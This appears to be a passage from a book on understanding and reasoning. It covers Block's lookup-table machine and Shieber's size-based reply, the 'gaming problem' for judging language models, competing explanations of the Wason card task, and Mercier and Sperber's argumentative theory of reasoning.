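Searle's room and the octopus both leave open what inside the system might amount to understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that leaves almost no doubt about this. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That definition improves on Turing's game because it doesn't depend on a judge whom a clever program might fool.

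Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those that read as a conversation in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They store these strings in a machine, which works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
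3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block describes a machine that gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator says, using replies its programmers stored in advance. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and stored it for that point in the conversation. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". So two systems could behave equally well in every possible conversation while only one of them is intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

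One objection to Block's argument is that it is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. In reply, Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make good films, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. It would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent, but his argument excludes only certain kinds of processing. A sceptic about language models therefore has to show that they use one of the excluded kinds, not just that they process information differently from humans.

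Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replies with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second in one game and first in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Anyone who learns this stops thinking that Jones is good at chess, without changing what they mean by "good at chess".

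McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies by imagining that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind and that we would call intelligent. Programmers often make software faster by computing results in advance and storing them. If an automatic process did this to the whole program, for every possible hour of conversation, it would produce Block's table without anyone having thought of the replies. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the intelligent program, and that we can't rule out that it is equally intelligent.

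But storing the results of a calculation is different from calculating. A printed multiplication table gives the right answer to 7 × 8 without multiplying, whether a clerk or a computer produced it. If there was intelligence in McDermott's case, it was in the process that filled in the table. Block's conclusion seems right, at least as a claim about what is conceivable.

### How big the table would be

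Suppose that the vocabulary has 10,000 words and a conversation is 1,000 words long. Each word can be any of 10,000, so the number of strings is

10,000^1000 = (10^4)^1000 = 10^4000.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one whole conversation, together they could store only one in every 10^3920 possible conversations. With a vocabulary of 10^4 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of just 20 words, so storing those strings alone would use every atom.

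Most of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. If only 10 of the 10,000 words made sense at each point, 10^1000 conversations would remain. Block also describes a smaller table that stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator supplies half the words, this halves the exponent, reducing the count to 10^2000. Block's own rough count, which assumes 100 sentences drawn from 10^15 meaningful ones, is 10^1500.

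Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates how long a conversation such a machine could survive. He starts with an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information and generously raises it to 10^200. English carries roughly 5 bits per word, because context makes most words fairly predictable. A conversation carrying *n* bits has about 2^n possible versions, and 2^n reaches 10^200 when *n* is about 670, which is around 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), shortens the estimate by accounting for the time communication takes. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises the result as a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

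Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. If matter had been infinitely divisible, for example, the tapes could have fit in a human head. Shieber accepts this but argues that anyone testing an actual machine can ignore the possibility of a table larger than the universe.

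### Proof and evidence

Block and Shieber are therefore defending different claims, and both can be right. Block argues that no behaviour, however good, logically entails understanding. Shieber argues that some behaviour is strong enough evidence to make the absence of intelligence extremely unlikely, and the same reasoning applies to understanding. Philosophers B. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think that Turing needed only a claim about the actual world. In terms of the likelihood ratio, entailment would require a system without understanding to have zero probability of passing. Block shows that this probability is above zero, but it may still be small enough to ignore.

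Shieber makes the evidential claim precise by defining a system as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A tester draws *k* of these sequences at random and passes the system if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. A system without the general capacity then has a probability of less than e^(−0.0625*k*) of passing, which is less than 1 in 10^27 when *k* = 1,000.

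Choosing questions at random matters because judges who make small talk, and examiners who set the usual textbook problems, draw on a small, predictable part of the possible questions. A system could do very well on those and badly on the rest. To pass a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions, it needs only a table of 1,000 answers, which fits easily on a phone.

A language model could not be Block's machine for open-ended conversation, because it has too few parameters to store all the strings it would need. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^3 = 10^12 three-word strings, so a trillion parameters would cover only those, even if each stored a separate string. When a model succeeds on a wide enough range of problems that nobody could have listed in advance, it must be using some regularity in them.

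Even if the complete table is ruled out, a system without understanding might still pass. Block himself suggested a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, which responds to the word "father" by asking what else comes to mind about your father. A procedure can also be compact and general but still be a shortcut, like the one-line recipe for problems about two pipes filling a tank. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument against the test, and says that some other argument might succeed.

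### When the system has read about the signs

A test-taker may also show signs of understanding because it has encountered descriptions of them. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. They raised it in *What Has Feelings?* (2023) when discussing sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain.

Animals' behaviour can be good evidence that they feel pain. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that hermit crabs given small electric shocks were more likely to abandon a shell of a kind they liked less. This suggests that the crabs weigh the shock against the value of the shell rather than reacting by simple reflex. The evidence isn't conclusive, but the crabs can't have learned this behaviour from written descriptions of animals in pain.

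A language model's training text is full of people saying that they hurt and describing what they did about it. A model that learned to predict this text would produce convincing reports of pain whether or not it felt anything. Behaviour that was evidence of sentience in the crab is almost as likely in a model without sentience as in one with it, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. A longer list of behavioural signs wouldn't help if the list, or the behaviour on it, is also in the training text.

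Part of this applies to understanding. Teachers reasonably take it as a sign of understanding when a student says "Oh, I see", hesitates in the right places or stops mid-proof to say that a step can't be right. But models learn from text that contains all of these, along with many thousands of good explanations of why √2 is irrational. These signs are therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student, and a fluent, original-sounding explanation is also much weaker evidence.

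Unlike a report of pain, a solution to a new problem can be checked against a correct answer. A mathematician can check, for example, whether the √2 proof still works with 12 in place of 2. (It doesn't, since 12 divides 6² but not 6.) A model can imitate the manner of someone who sees this without seeing it. But to solve problem after problem correctly when the answers aren't in its training text, it needs some procedure for finding them. The gaming problem therefore weakens the evidence from transfer, error detection and response to counterfactual change much less than the evidence from explanation, provided that the cases are new. For sentience, Birch and Andrews suggest looking past behaviour to how the system works inside, and researchers have begun to do this for reasoning as well.

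## Why people fail simple logic tests: evolutionary explanations

Human scores on reasoning tests are also hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for sixty years about one puzzle, which the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. It uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must a person turn over to check whether this is true of the four cards?

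Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, so the solution is to ask whether each card could have both.

- A: turn it over. An odd number on the back would break the rule.
- K: leave it. The rule covers only vowels, so any number is allowed.
- 4: leave it. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant.
- 7: turn it over. A vowel on the back would break the rule.

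Psychologists write the rule as "if P, then Q", where P is having a vowel and Q is having an even number. The correct choice, A and 7, is therefore "P and not-Q".

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave the problem got it right. The most common choice was A and 4, at 46%, and another 33% chose A alone. Later studies of such abstract versions typically find that about 10% of people solve them. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that very few participants got it right even when Wason told them, with examples, not to read the rule backwards, as if it also meant that every even number has a vowel behind it.

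In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep* (Brase, 2014) describes a version in which anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and four cards, each showing one person's drink or age, read beer, soda, 17 and 22. The officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the 17-year-old's drink, so the correct cards are again P and not-Q. Nautilus reports that 75% of Griggs and Cox's participants solved the task.

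The simplest explanation is that students remember examples of underage drinking, so they easily think of a 17-year-old with a beer. This also fits an earlier finding that British participants did better with a rule about postage on sealed envelopes, at a time when unsealed mail was cheaper to send in Britain. Griggs and Cox could not repeat that result with Americans, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*.

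### A detector of cheaters

The psychologist Leda Cosmides thought the important feature of the drinking rule was that people could cheat on it. She argued that when people exchange favours, someone who takes favours and never returns them does better than everyone else, so exchange will die out unless the others can recognise such people. In *The logic of social exchange* (1989), she therefore proposed that natural selection gave humans a specialised procedure for reasoning about exchanges, which checks for anyone who has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it.

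To rule out memory, Cosmides used a rule that no student could have met before: if a man eats cassava root, his face must be tattooed. In one story, cassava root was a rationed aphrodisiac, and only tattooed men were entitled to it. In the other, tattooed men lived in a different place from other men and perhaps ate what grew there. Cosmides alternated this rule with a second one, about duiker meat and ostrich eggshells, so that no student saw the same rule in both stories.

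When the rule was a social contract, 75% of 24 Harvard students chose P and not-Q, but only 21% did so when the rule was a description. In a second experiment, where the contract was a private bargain between two people, the figures were 71% and 25%. Students also solved the strange contracts more often than a familiar rule about transport, which 46% solved in the first experiment and 38% in the second. This is strong evidence against the memory explanation, since nobody had memories of tattoos and cassava to draw on.

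Cosmides tested whether contracts simply help people to think logically by switching the two halves of the rule, so that it became "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The cheater is still a man who eats cassava without a tattoo, but the man who literally breaks the rule is now one who has a tattoo and does not eat cassava. People looking for cheaters should therefore choose different cards from people looking for violations of the rule.

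| Order of the rule | Cards a cheater could be behind | Students who chose them | Logically correct cards | Students who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Eats cassava; no tattoo | 75% | Eats cassava; no tattoo | 75% |
| Switched | Eats cassava; no tattoo | 67% | Has tattoo; eats something else | 4% |

In the switched version of the private bargain, 75% of students chose the cheater's cards and none chose the logical pair. So the students who gave the logical answer in the standard version were probably using a method that gives that answer only when the rule is worded in the standard order, rather than applying a general rule of logic.

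### What the rule brings to mind

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, doubted that people reason about the cards at all. They argued that people choose whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the rule. Listeners expect a statement to tell them something worth knowing without too much effort. So they draw the consequences that come to mind most easily, stop once they have found enough of a point in the statement, and choose the cards that bear on those consequences. A rule about vowels and even numbers brings both to mind, but a vowel paired with an odd number is harder to picture, and people have no reason to care about it.

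If this is right, an experimenter should be able to elicit correct answers without a social contract by making exceptions to the rule easy to think of, making it matter whether there are any, and stating the rule naturally. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe such a problem. The ruler of an imaginary country, Bagurstan, has abolished unemployment benefits and claims that there are no serious social problems, because "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". The cards show a 32-year-old, a 79-year-old, someone with a job and someone without one. 70% of participants correctly chose the 32-year-old and the person without a job.

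The exceptions to the prince's claim are unemployed people, a familiar category with a common name, and their existence would embarrass him. In a control version, he claimed that people over 65 were without a job. An exception would be a working pensioner, who doesn't matter to anyone in the story, and only 25% of participants chose correctly. Both versions had the same prince, country and logical form. Nobody in either version had taken a benefit they weren't entitled to, so a mental mechanism for detecting cheaters cannot explain the difference.

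Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, tested the same people in several contexts on the rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% chose P and not-Q, the clients who might have broken it. When they were told that the rule had lapsed and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose P and not-Q, while 71% chose P and Q, the clients who might have had an unnecessary injection. Sperber and Girotto admit that Cosmides's theory also predicts a change, because nobody can cheat on a rule that has lapsed. The theory doesn't explain why most people then chose P and Q in particular.

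The switched rules are harder for the relevance account to explain. Sperber and Girotto reply with an example of a private exchange, "If you give me your watch, then I'll give you $10." Literally, only the person who made this promise can break it, by taking the watch and keeping the money. But the cards describe the people he made it to, who can't break it, so the literal answer is to turn over no cards. Participants have to find a sensible reading, and the obvious one is that anyone who gets $10 owes a watch. Under that reading, the cards that would expose a cheater are also the logically correct ones.

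This seems right for bargains, but less obviously so for Cosmides's tribal law, which is not a promise. If participants read that law as working in both directions, a tattooed man without cassava would also violate it, and they should have turned over all four cards. To give the answer they gave, they would also have to assume that nobody minds if a man who has earned his cassava doesn't eat it. That assumption is natural, but adding it brings this explanation close to the claim that participants were looking for cheaters.

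Cosmides and her colleagues later argued that when a general mechanism and a specialised one both apply to a problem, the specialised one should take over. Sperber and Girotto answer that participants can't recognise a contract until they have understood the story, and by then some cards will already seem relevant. They also object to experiments that ask participants directly to find cheaters. In one comparison, 68% of people chose correctly when looking for cheaters, 73% when looking for gliders (flying vehicles without an engine), and 91% when looking for an arbitrary category of food that wasn't Italian. Finding members of a category that someone has described is easy and doesn't require an evolved ability specific to that category.

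One experiment looks more favourable to the detector. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, gave Cosmides's problems to 281 psychology students in Belgium. Half of them also had to remember a pattern of four dots while they chose the cards. Remembering the dots made them worse at the descriptive version but had no effect on the contract version. Van Lier and colleagues take this as evidence that cheater detection is automatic. But the dots appeared after the students had read the story. If understanding the story had already made the right cards stand out, the dots had little left to interfere with, so the relevance account can explain the result equally well.

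Van Lier and colleagues also cite evidence for a cheater detector that the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon perform better on contract problems, and that damage to the brain's limbic system can cause a selective difficulty with social exchange. An account based on comprehension would have to explain why such damage spares people's understanding of other rules. Still, I think the relevance account explains the card choices somewhat better because it also predicts people's successes on problems without contracts, though it leaves open whether humans have a cheater detector. Sperber and Girotto themselves say that Cosmides's hypothesis is a good place to start and that these experiments have not yet tested it.

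### A sensible search for information

Both explanations accept that choosing A and 4 is a mistake. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think this choice is a reasonable way to look for evidence. In their reply to Sperber and colleagues, *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* (1995), they argue that a card seems relevant because of how much someone can expect to learn from it.

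Suppose a doctor wonders whether eating mushrooms from a certain wood always causes a rash. In a village of 1,000 people, 100 eat the mushrooms. Of the 900 who don't, 90 have a rash for some other reason. Among the 100 eaters, 10 will have a rash if the mushrooms are harmless, and all 100 will if the mushrooms always cause one. The doctor thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and can ask one more question about one villager.

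| What the doctor knows about the villager | What she asks | Chance of "yes" if the rule is true | Chance of "yes" if the mushrooms are harmless | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats the mushrooms (P) | Do you have a rash? | 100% | 10% | 0.76 bits |
| Has a rash (Q) | Do you eat the mushrooms? | 53% | 10% | 0.16 bits |
| Has no rash (not-Q) | Do you eat the mushrooms? | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
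| Doesn't eat them (not-P) | Do you have a rash? | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |

To test the rule that anyone who eats the mushrooms gets a rash, the doctor should first question the mushroom eaters (P) and then the people with a rash (Q). She can expect to learn about three times as much from people with a rash as from people without one. A villager who eats the mushrooms and has no rash would disprove the rule, but almost no one without a rash eats them, whether or not the rule is true. The doctor's best pair of questions is therefore P and Q, which is the usual mistake on Wason's cards.

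The example works because mushroom eaters and rashes are both rare, as causes and effects in everyday life often are. Even numbers aren't rare, however. If a fifth of the letters are vowels and half of the numbers are even, the same calculation gives about 0.11 bits for turning over the 7 and only 0.02 for the 4. So participants who choose the 4 must be carrying over an assumption of rarity from everyday life. They must also be treating the four cards as a sample from a larger pack, although the experimenter asked only about those four.

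The drinking-age problem needs a further explanation, because the officer already knows the law and is trying to catch people who break it, not to find out whether the rule is true. The two versions are therefore different questions, even though the correct answer to both is the same pair of cards, and it should be less surprising that people treat them differently.

### Fast answers and slow corrections

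A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Dual-process theories explain such mistakes by dividing thinking into two kinds. Fast, effortless intuition suggests 10 cents. Slow, effortful reasoning can correct that answer, but people often don't bother to check it. With Wason's cards, people intuitively pick the A and the 4 because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers, and they have to stop and think to see why the 7 matters. The students who did worse on the descriptive version while remembering dots fit this explanation well, since remembering the dots took up some of the attention that slow reasoning needs.

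According to the theory, people who get the right answer also usually start with the wrong one and then correct it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in *Fast logic?* (2017), using problems in which a tempting belief conflicts with logic. For example, if all flowers need water and roses need water, it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, even though they are. Participants first had to answer almost immediately, while also remembering a pattern. Then they could take as long as they liked and change their answer. Most of those who were right at the end had been right the first time, though some had corrected a wrong answer.

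Slow thinking can also make matters worse. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) cites evidence that people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to justify it instead of correcting it. In 1976, Wason and Jonathan Evans gave people the card problem with a supposed solution, and people readily explained why it was right, even when it was wrong. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects mistakes, but they doubt it does so often enough to explain why humans evolved it.

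### Would natural selection make people reason well?

According to an old argument, people must reason well, even if they fail simple logic tests, because otherwise they would not have survived. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave a famous version in *Natural Kinds* (1969). Animals learn by expecting similar things to behave in similar ways, and Quine asked why their sense of similarity should match the way the world works. He answered that creatures who always generalise wrongly "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". For example, a bird that treats all red berries as alike when half of them are poisonous will leave few descendants.

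Quine was explaining why induction works as well as it does. Others have drawn the stronger conclusion that natural selection favours true beliefs and so guarantees that human reasoning is basically sound. The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked this argument in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Evolution doesn't always produce the best design, partly because selection can only work on the variations that arise. And the best design for survival doesn't necessarily produce the most true beliefs, because accuracy takes time and energy, and some mistakes do far more harm than others.

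Suppose an animal hears 100 rustles in the grass, 5 of them made by snakes and 95 by the wind. It loses 1 unit of energy each time it runs away and 200 each time it stays put when there is a snake. A nervous animal takes every rustle for a snake and always runs. A careful animal recognises 4 of the 5 snakes and never mistakes the wind for a snake.

| Animal | Wrong judgements | Cost of running | Cost of bites | Total cost |
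|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 95 of 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 1 of 100 | 4 | 200 | 204 |

The careful animal is right 99% of the time but loses twice as much. If a bite meant a loss of only 10, its total loss would be 14, and the more accurate animal would easily do better. So Quine's argument works best where the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. Cartwright (2016), in *Evolution and Human Behaviour*, suggests that similar reasoning might explain why humans seem especially good at detecting cheats.

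The example doesn't prove that selection favours false beliefs, because the nervous animal need not believe anything false. It may believe, correctly, that there is a 5% chance of a snake, and run because 5% of 200 is 10, which is more than 1. An animal that weighed chances and losses like this would do at least as well as the nervous one, and better if it could sometimes be sure that it was hearing the wind. But selection acts on whether the animal runs, and an animal that runs at every rustle gets the same result with much simpler processing. The survival of its descendants is therefore no evidence that they can weigh chances.

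The argument is even less useful for Wason's card task. Cosmides notes that humans spent over 99% of their evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers. Turning over the right card would not have helped them have more children. Brase concludes that the only standard selection applies in every case is to "survive and reproduce", and that different problems, such as avoiding disease and finding allies, call for different ways of thinking. People could then be excellent at some inferences and poor at others of the same logical form.

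### One person, two scores

Cosmides and Tooby (2015) say they chose to study reasoning partly because people widely regard it as the clearest case of a general-purpose ability, one that works the same way on any subject. If it were, a test of "if P, then Q" would measure much the same thing with any content, which is very hard to reconcile with the results. In Cosmides's first experiment, all 24 students did both a contract problem and a descriptive one. Eighteen solved the contract problem and five solved the descriptive one, so at least 13 passed one test of the rule and failed the other, most of them within about ten minutes.

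Neither score alone measures a general grasp of conditional rules. For example, suppose that 10 in 100 people solve the abstract version, that they are exactly the people who have this general grasp, and that they all solve the drinking-age version too. If 75 in 100 people solve the drinking-age version, 65 of them do so without the general grasp. A correct answer on that version then raises the probability that a person has the general grasp from 10% to only 10/75, or about 13%.

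Failing the abstract version also doesn't show that the other 90 lack the capacity. They may have found the question odd or treated the cards as a sample from a larger set. People who fail it alone often solve it when they can discuss it in a group. The officer who checks the 17-year-old's drink can see why a not-Q card matters in at least one case, though she may not be able to do the same with all kinds of content.

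A tester who wants to measure that ability has to vary the content and the logic one at a time. The same applies to testing language models, because their answers also change with the content. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a right answer. On Cosmides's switched law, a marker who applied the rule literally would have passed one of the 24 students, while a marker who wanted the cheaters caught would have passed 16.

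## The argumentative theory: reasoning as persuading and judging others

Wason's card task becomes much easier when people can talk it over. About one person in ten solves the abstract version alone, but in the best-known experiment with groups, most of the groups solved it. In their argumentative theory, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others gave them. The groups' success would be strange if reasoning had evolved to help each person think better in private.

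### Why speakers give reasons

Mercier and Sperber made the case for the theory in a 2011 article and extended it in their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). Their argument starts from communication rather than logic. Suppose a man tells a woman from the next village that the river isn't safe to cross today.

1. Communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it. Listeners who lost by listening would stop, and then nobody would have a reason to speak.
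2. Speakers can gain by misleading people. A deer's antlers are an honest sign of strength, because a weak animal could not afford to grow them. Words cost almost nothing, and a man who wants the fish on the far bank for himself can also say that the river isn't safe.
3. Listeners therefore need epistemic vigilance, which is Mercier and Sperber's name for the capacities that guard them against misinformation. They consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.
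4. Vigilance also keeps out true information. A woman who has crossed the river every day for years will not take a near-stranger's word that it is dangerous.
5. The speaker can give her reasons. It rained in the hills all night, and the water has turned brown. She can see the water for herself, and she knows what rain does to the river. It now makes less sense for her to accept these premises and reject the conclusion than to change her mind, and she doesn't have to trust the speaker any more than before.
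6. This works only if she can tell good reasons from bad ones. Otherwise, the man who wants the fish could talk her round as well.

Sperber (2017) argues in *The Function of Reason* that it makes no evolutionary sense for reasoning to be a tool for manipulating others that has little to do with truth, which is how many people understood the theory when it became widely known. If some people could profit by harming others with arguments, their victims would evolve defences or stop listening, and producing arguments would then be useless.

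The theory also covers how reasoning works. People infer things all the time without thinking of any reasons, as when a cyclist sees a car's wheels turn and brakes. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning is another kind of intuitive inference, one about reasons. For example, most people who hear Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" find it convincing at once, although philosophers still argue about what makes it a good argument. This fits Ryle's point that a thinker must at some point proceed without consulting another rule. Sterelny, in *Why reason?*, accepts most of the evolutionary case but doubts that the mind contains a specialised mechanism of this kind. The evidence below mostly concerns what people do with arguments, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the mechanism.

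### Convincing others and justifying oneself

In their 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber added a second function of reasoning, which is to justify what people have already done. This wider theory is often called interactionist.

Mercier illustrates the original function of reasoning with an example in *The Argumentative Theory*. Sarah wants to rent a flat in Soho, and Martin prefers one in Brooklyn. He points out that the Brooklyn rent is lower, hoping to change her mind. If Martin had instead signed the Brooklyn lease without asking her, and explained that the agent wanted an answer by noon, he would be trying to show that she can still rely on him, not to convince her of anything about the flats.

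An argument about the flats is useful to Sarah only if it is a good one, but a justification can convince others even if it is false. Whatever reason Martin gives for signing, he may have done it because he was tired of viewing flats. Mercier and Sperber accept this, and say that the reasons people give for their behaviour are often not what caused it.

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, finds it hard to see how such justifications could be useful. Mercier and Sperber say that justifications help people know what to expect of one another, decide whom to trust, and coordinate. But Sarah can't learn why Martin acted from a reason he made up. One answer is that she can hold him to it, which Mercier and Sperber hint at when they say that reasons express commitments. If Martin says a deadline excused him for signing without asking, he has to accept the same excuse from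 Sarah, and he can't use it when there is no deadline. This helps Sarah predict what Martin will do, as long as he minds being caught in an inconsistency.

### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

If people produce arguments to convince others, they should show a strong *myside bias* (which many psychologists call confirmation bias), the tendency to find reasons for what they already believe. For example, someone who wants a flat in Brooklyn will not convince others by listing the advantages of Soho.

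Mercier also expects speakers to be lazy. When Martin says his commute would be shorter, Sarah might reply that hers would be longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Preparing an answer to every possible objection would take Martin a great deal of effort, so it is easier for him to wait and answer the one she raises.

Listeners should be different. A listener who accepts weak arguments will be misled, and one who rejects strong arguments will miss things worth knowing. So the theory implies that people are more demanding, and also fairer, when they judge other people's arguments than when they produce their own. From this asymmetry Mercier works out when reasoning should help:

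| | No disagreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People find reasons for their first answer and accept weak ones | People find reasons for each of their conflicting intuitions, and the easiest to defend wins |
| Discussing with others | Reasons for the shared view pile up unexamined, and the group may become more extreme | Weak arguments fail, and the best-defended view gains ground |

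Someone who immediately thinks the ball costs 10 cents is in the top left cell. She looks for a reason to say 10 cents, finds one that sounds all right, and has nobody to point out the mistake.

Evidence that people produce one-sided arguments is older than the theory. In studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn asked people questions such as what causes school failure, and gave them time to think. People offered rather shallow arguments for their own view and seldom anticipated objections. They can find objections, though. When researchers asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different one, nearly all could argue against it.

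Evidence also suggests that people judge arguments sensibly. In 1979 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for introducing a compulsory final exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak arguments, such as a graduate student's complaint that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students do. Students whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Even three-year-olds are more likely to believe someone who says that a dog went this way "because I've seen him go in this direction" than someone who says it went this way because it went in this direction.

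Unlike these studies, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) compares how people treat the same argument when they produce it and when they evaluate it as someone else's. Participants solved several reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated other people's answers and arguments on the same problems. For one problem, the experimenters showed each participant her own argument as if it were someone else's. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument. They were more likely to reject it if it defended a wrong answer.

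Myside bias could explain the other results, but not the last one. The trick also misled participants about what they had answered, so a participant might have rejected the argument simply because it seemed to contradict her own view. That would not make her better at telling her wrong answers from her right ones. The percentages leave out everyone who noticed the trick, and they may be the people who had thought hardest about what they wrote, so the effect could be smaller in people generally.

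Other evidence suggests that calling listeners "objective" goes too far. In a survey experiment on energy policy, *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) found that people rated arguments that fitted their existing attitudes as more persuasive. A model that included this bias also explained changes in people's attitudes better than one in which they weighed arguments neutrally. Mercier explains such results by proposing that people judge an argument fairly and then think of counterarguments, which nobody is there to answer. These two steps are hard to separate in practice. But some of this bias is reasonable. Anyone who sees a five-line proof that √4 is irrational should suspect a mistake before finding it, because the conclusion is false. The theory is compatible with a fair amount of bias in listeners, provided that good arguments still persuade them more than bad ones.

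### What groups add

In a famous experiment published in 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract card task to some students alone and to others in small groups that had to discuss it. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, report about 9% correct alone and 70% in groups, while Mercier and Sperber put the group figure at 80%. Massolo and colleagues also report two later studies with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

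Groups have an obvious advantage, which is that only one member has to see the answer. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.91^5 ≈ 0.38.

So even if every solver convinced her whole group, only 38% of groups would succeed. The other successful groups must have reached an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Mercier and Sperber say that this often happens, because several people can each be partly right and the discussion keeps the correct parts. For example, one person might see that the 4 can't break the rule, and another that the 7 could. In the study where 20% of individuals and 63% of groups succeeded, solvers convincing the others would be enough to explain the result, since groups of four would contain a solver 59% of the time and groups of five 67%.

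Mercier and Sperber doubt that people win over their groups by seeming clever or sure of themselves, since transcripts show that most people change their minds only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. They also doubt that groups do better simply because they try harder, since paying people, even quite a lot, generally does not improve their performance on reasoning problems.

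Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested confidence directly in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say that there isn't enough information, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

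Many participants changed their minds after reading an argument for the correct answer, even though they couldn't tell how confident its author was. Hardly anyone was persuaded by an argument for a wrong answer. People who had been very sure of their mistaken answer were as likely to change it as those who had been unsure. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when she wasn't the most confident. Many of those she convinced could then solve new problems of the same kind alone. This finding is the most useful for studying understanding, because merely giving in to a forceful colleague would not have helped people solve new problems.

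By contrast, explaining an answer to nobody in particular helps little. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) report in *Thinking together* that only 5% of participants in Trouche, Sander and Mercier's study changed their minds after putting their own reasons into words.

### Other cultures and harder questions

Most of this research used students in rich Western countries. Mercier's review describes similar gains from discussion among Japanese students and among adults in a traditional Maya community, which makes it less likely that groups do well only where schools teach debate. Five-year-olds and ten-year-olds also did better in groups.

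The results from Argentina are less clear. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 students eight syllogisms, some alone and some in groups of three to five, and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. Groups got 6.07 right on average and individuals 5.70. This difference is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they treat the 120 people in groups as independent even though each group agreed on one answer. Groups did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, getting only about half right, compared with 61% for individuals. One such argument had the premises that writers are never actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if every writer were a famous woman. In a second study with 115 students,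 groups again did slightly worse on these items, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The theory can explain this, since people who all believe a conclusion have little reason to attack an argument for it. But because this explanation could cover both the successes and failures of groups, testing it requires a separate measure of how much the members disagreed beforehand.

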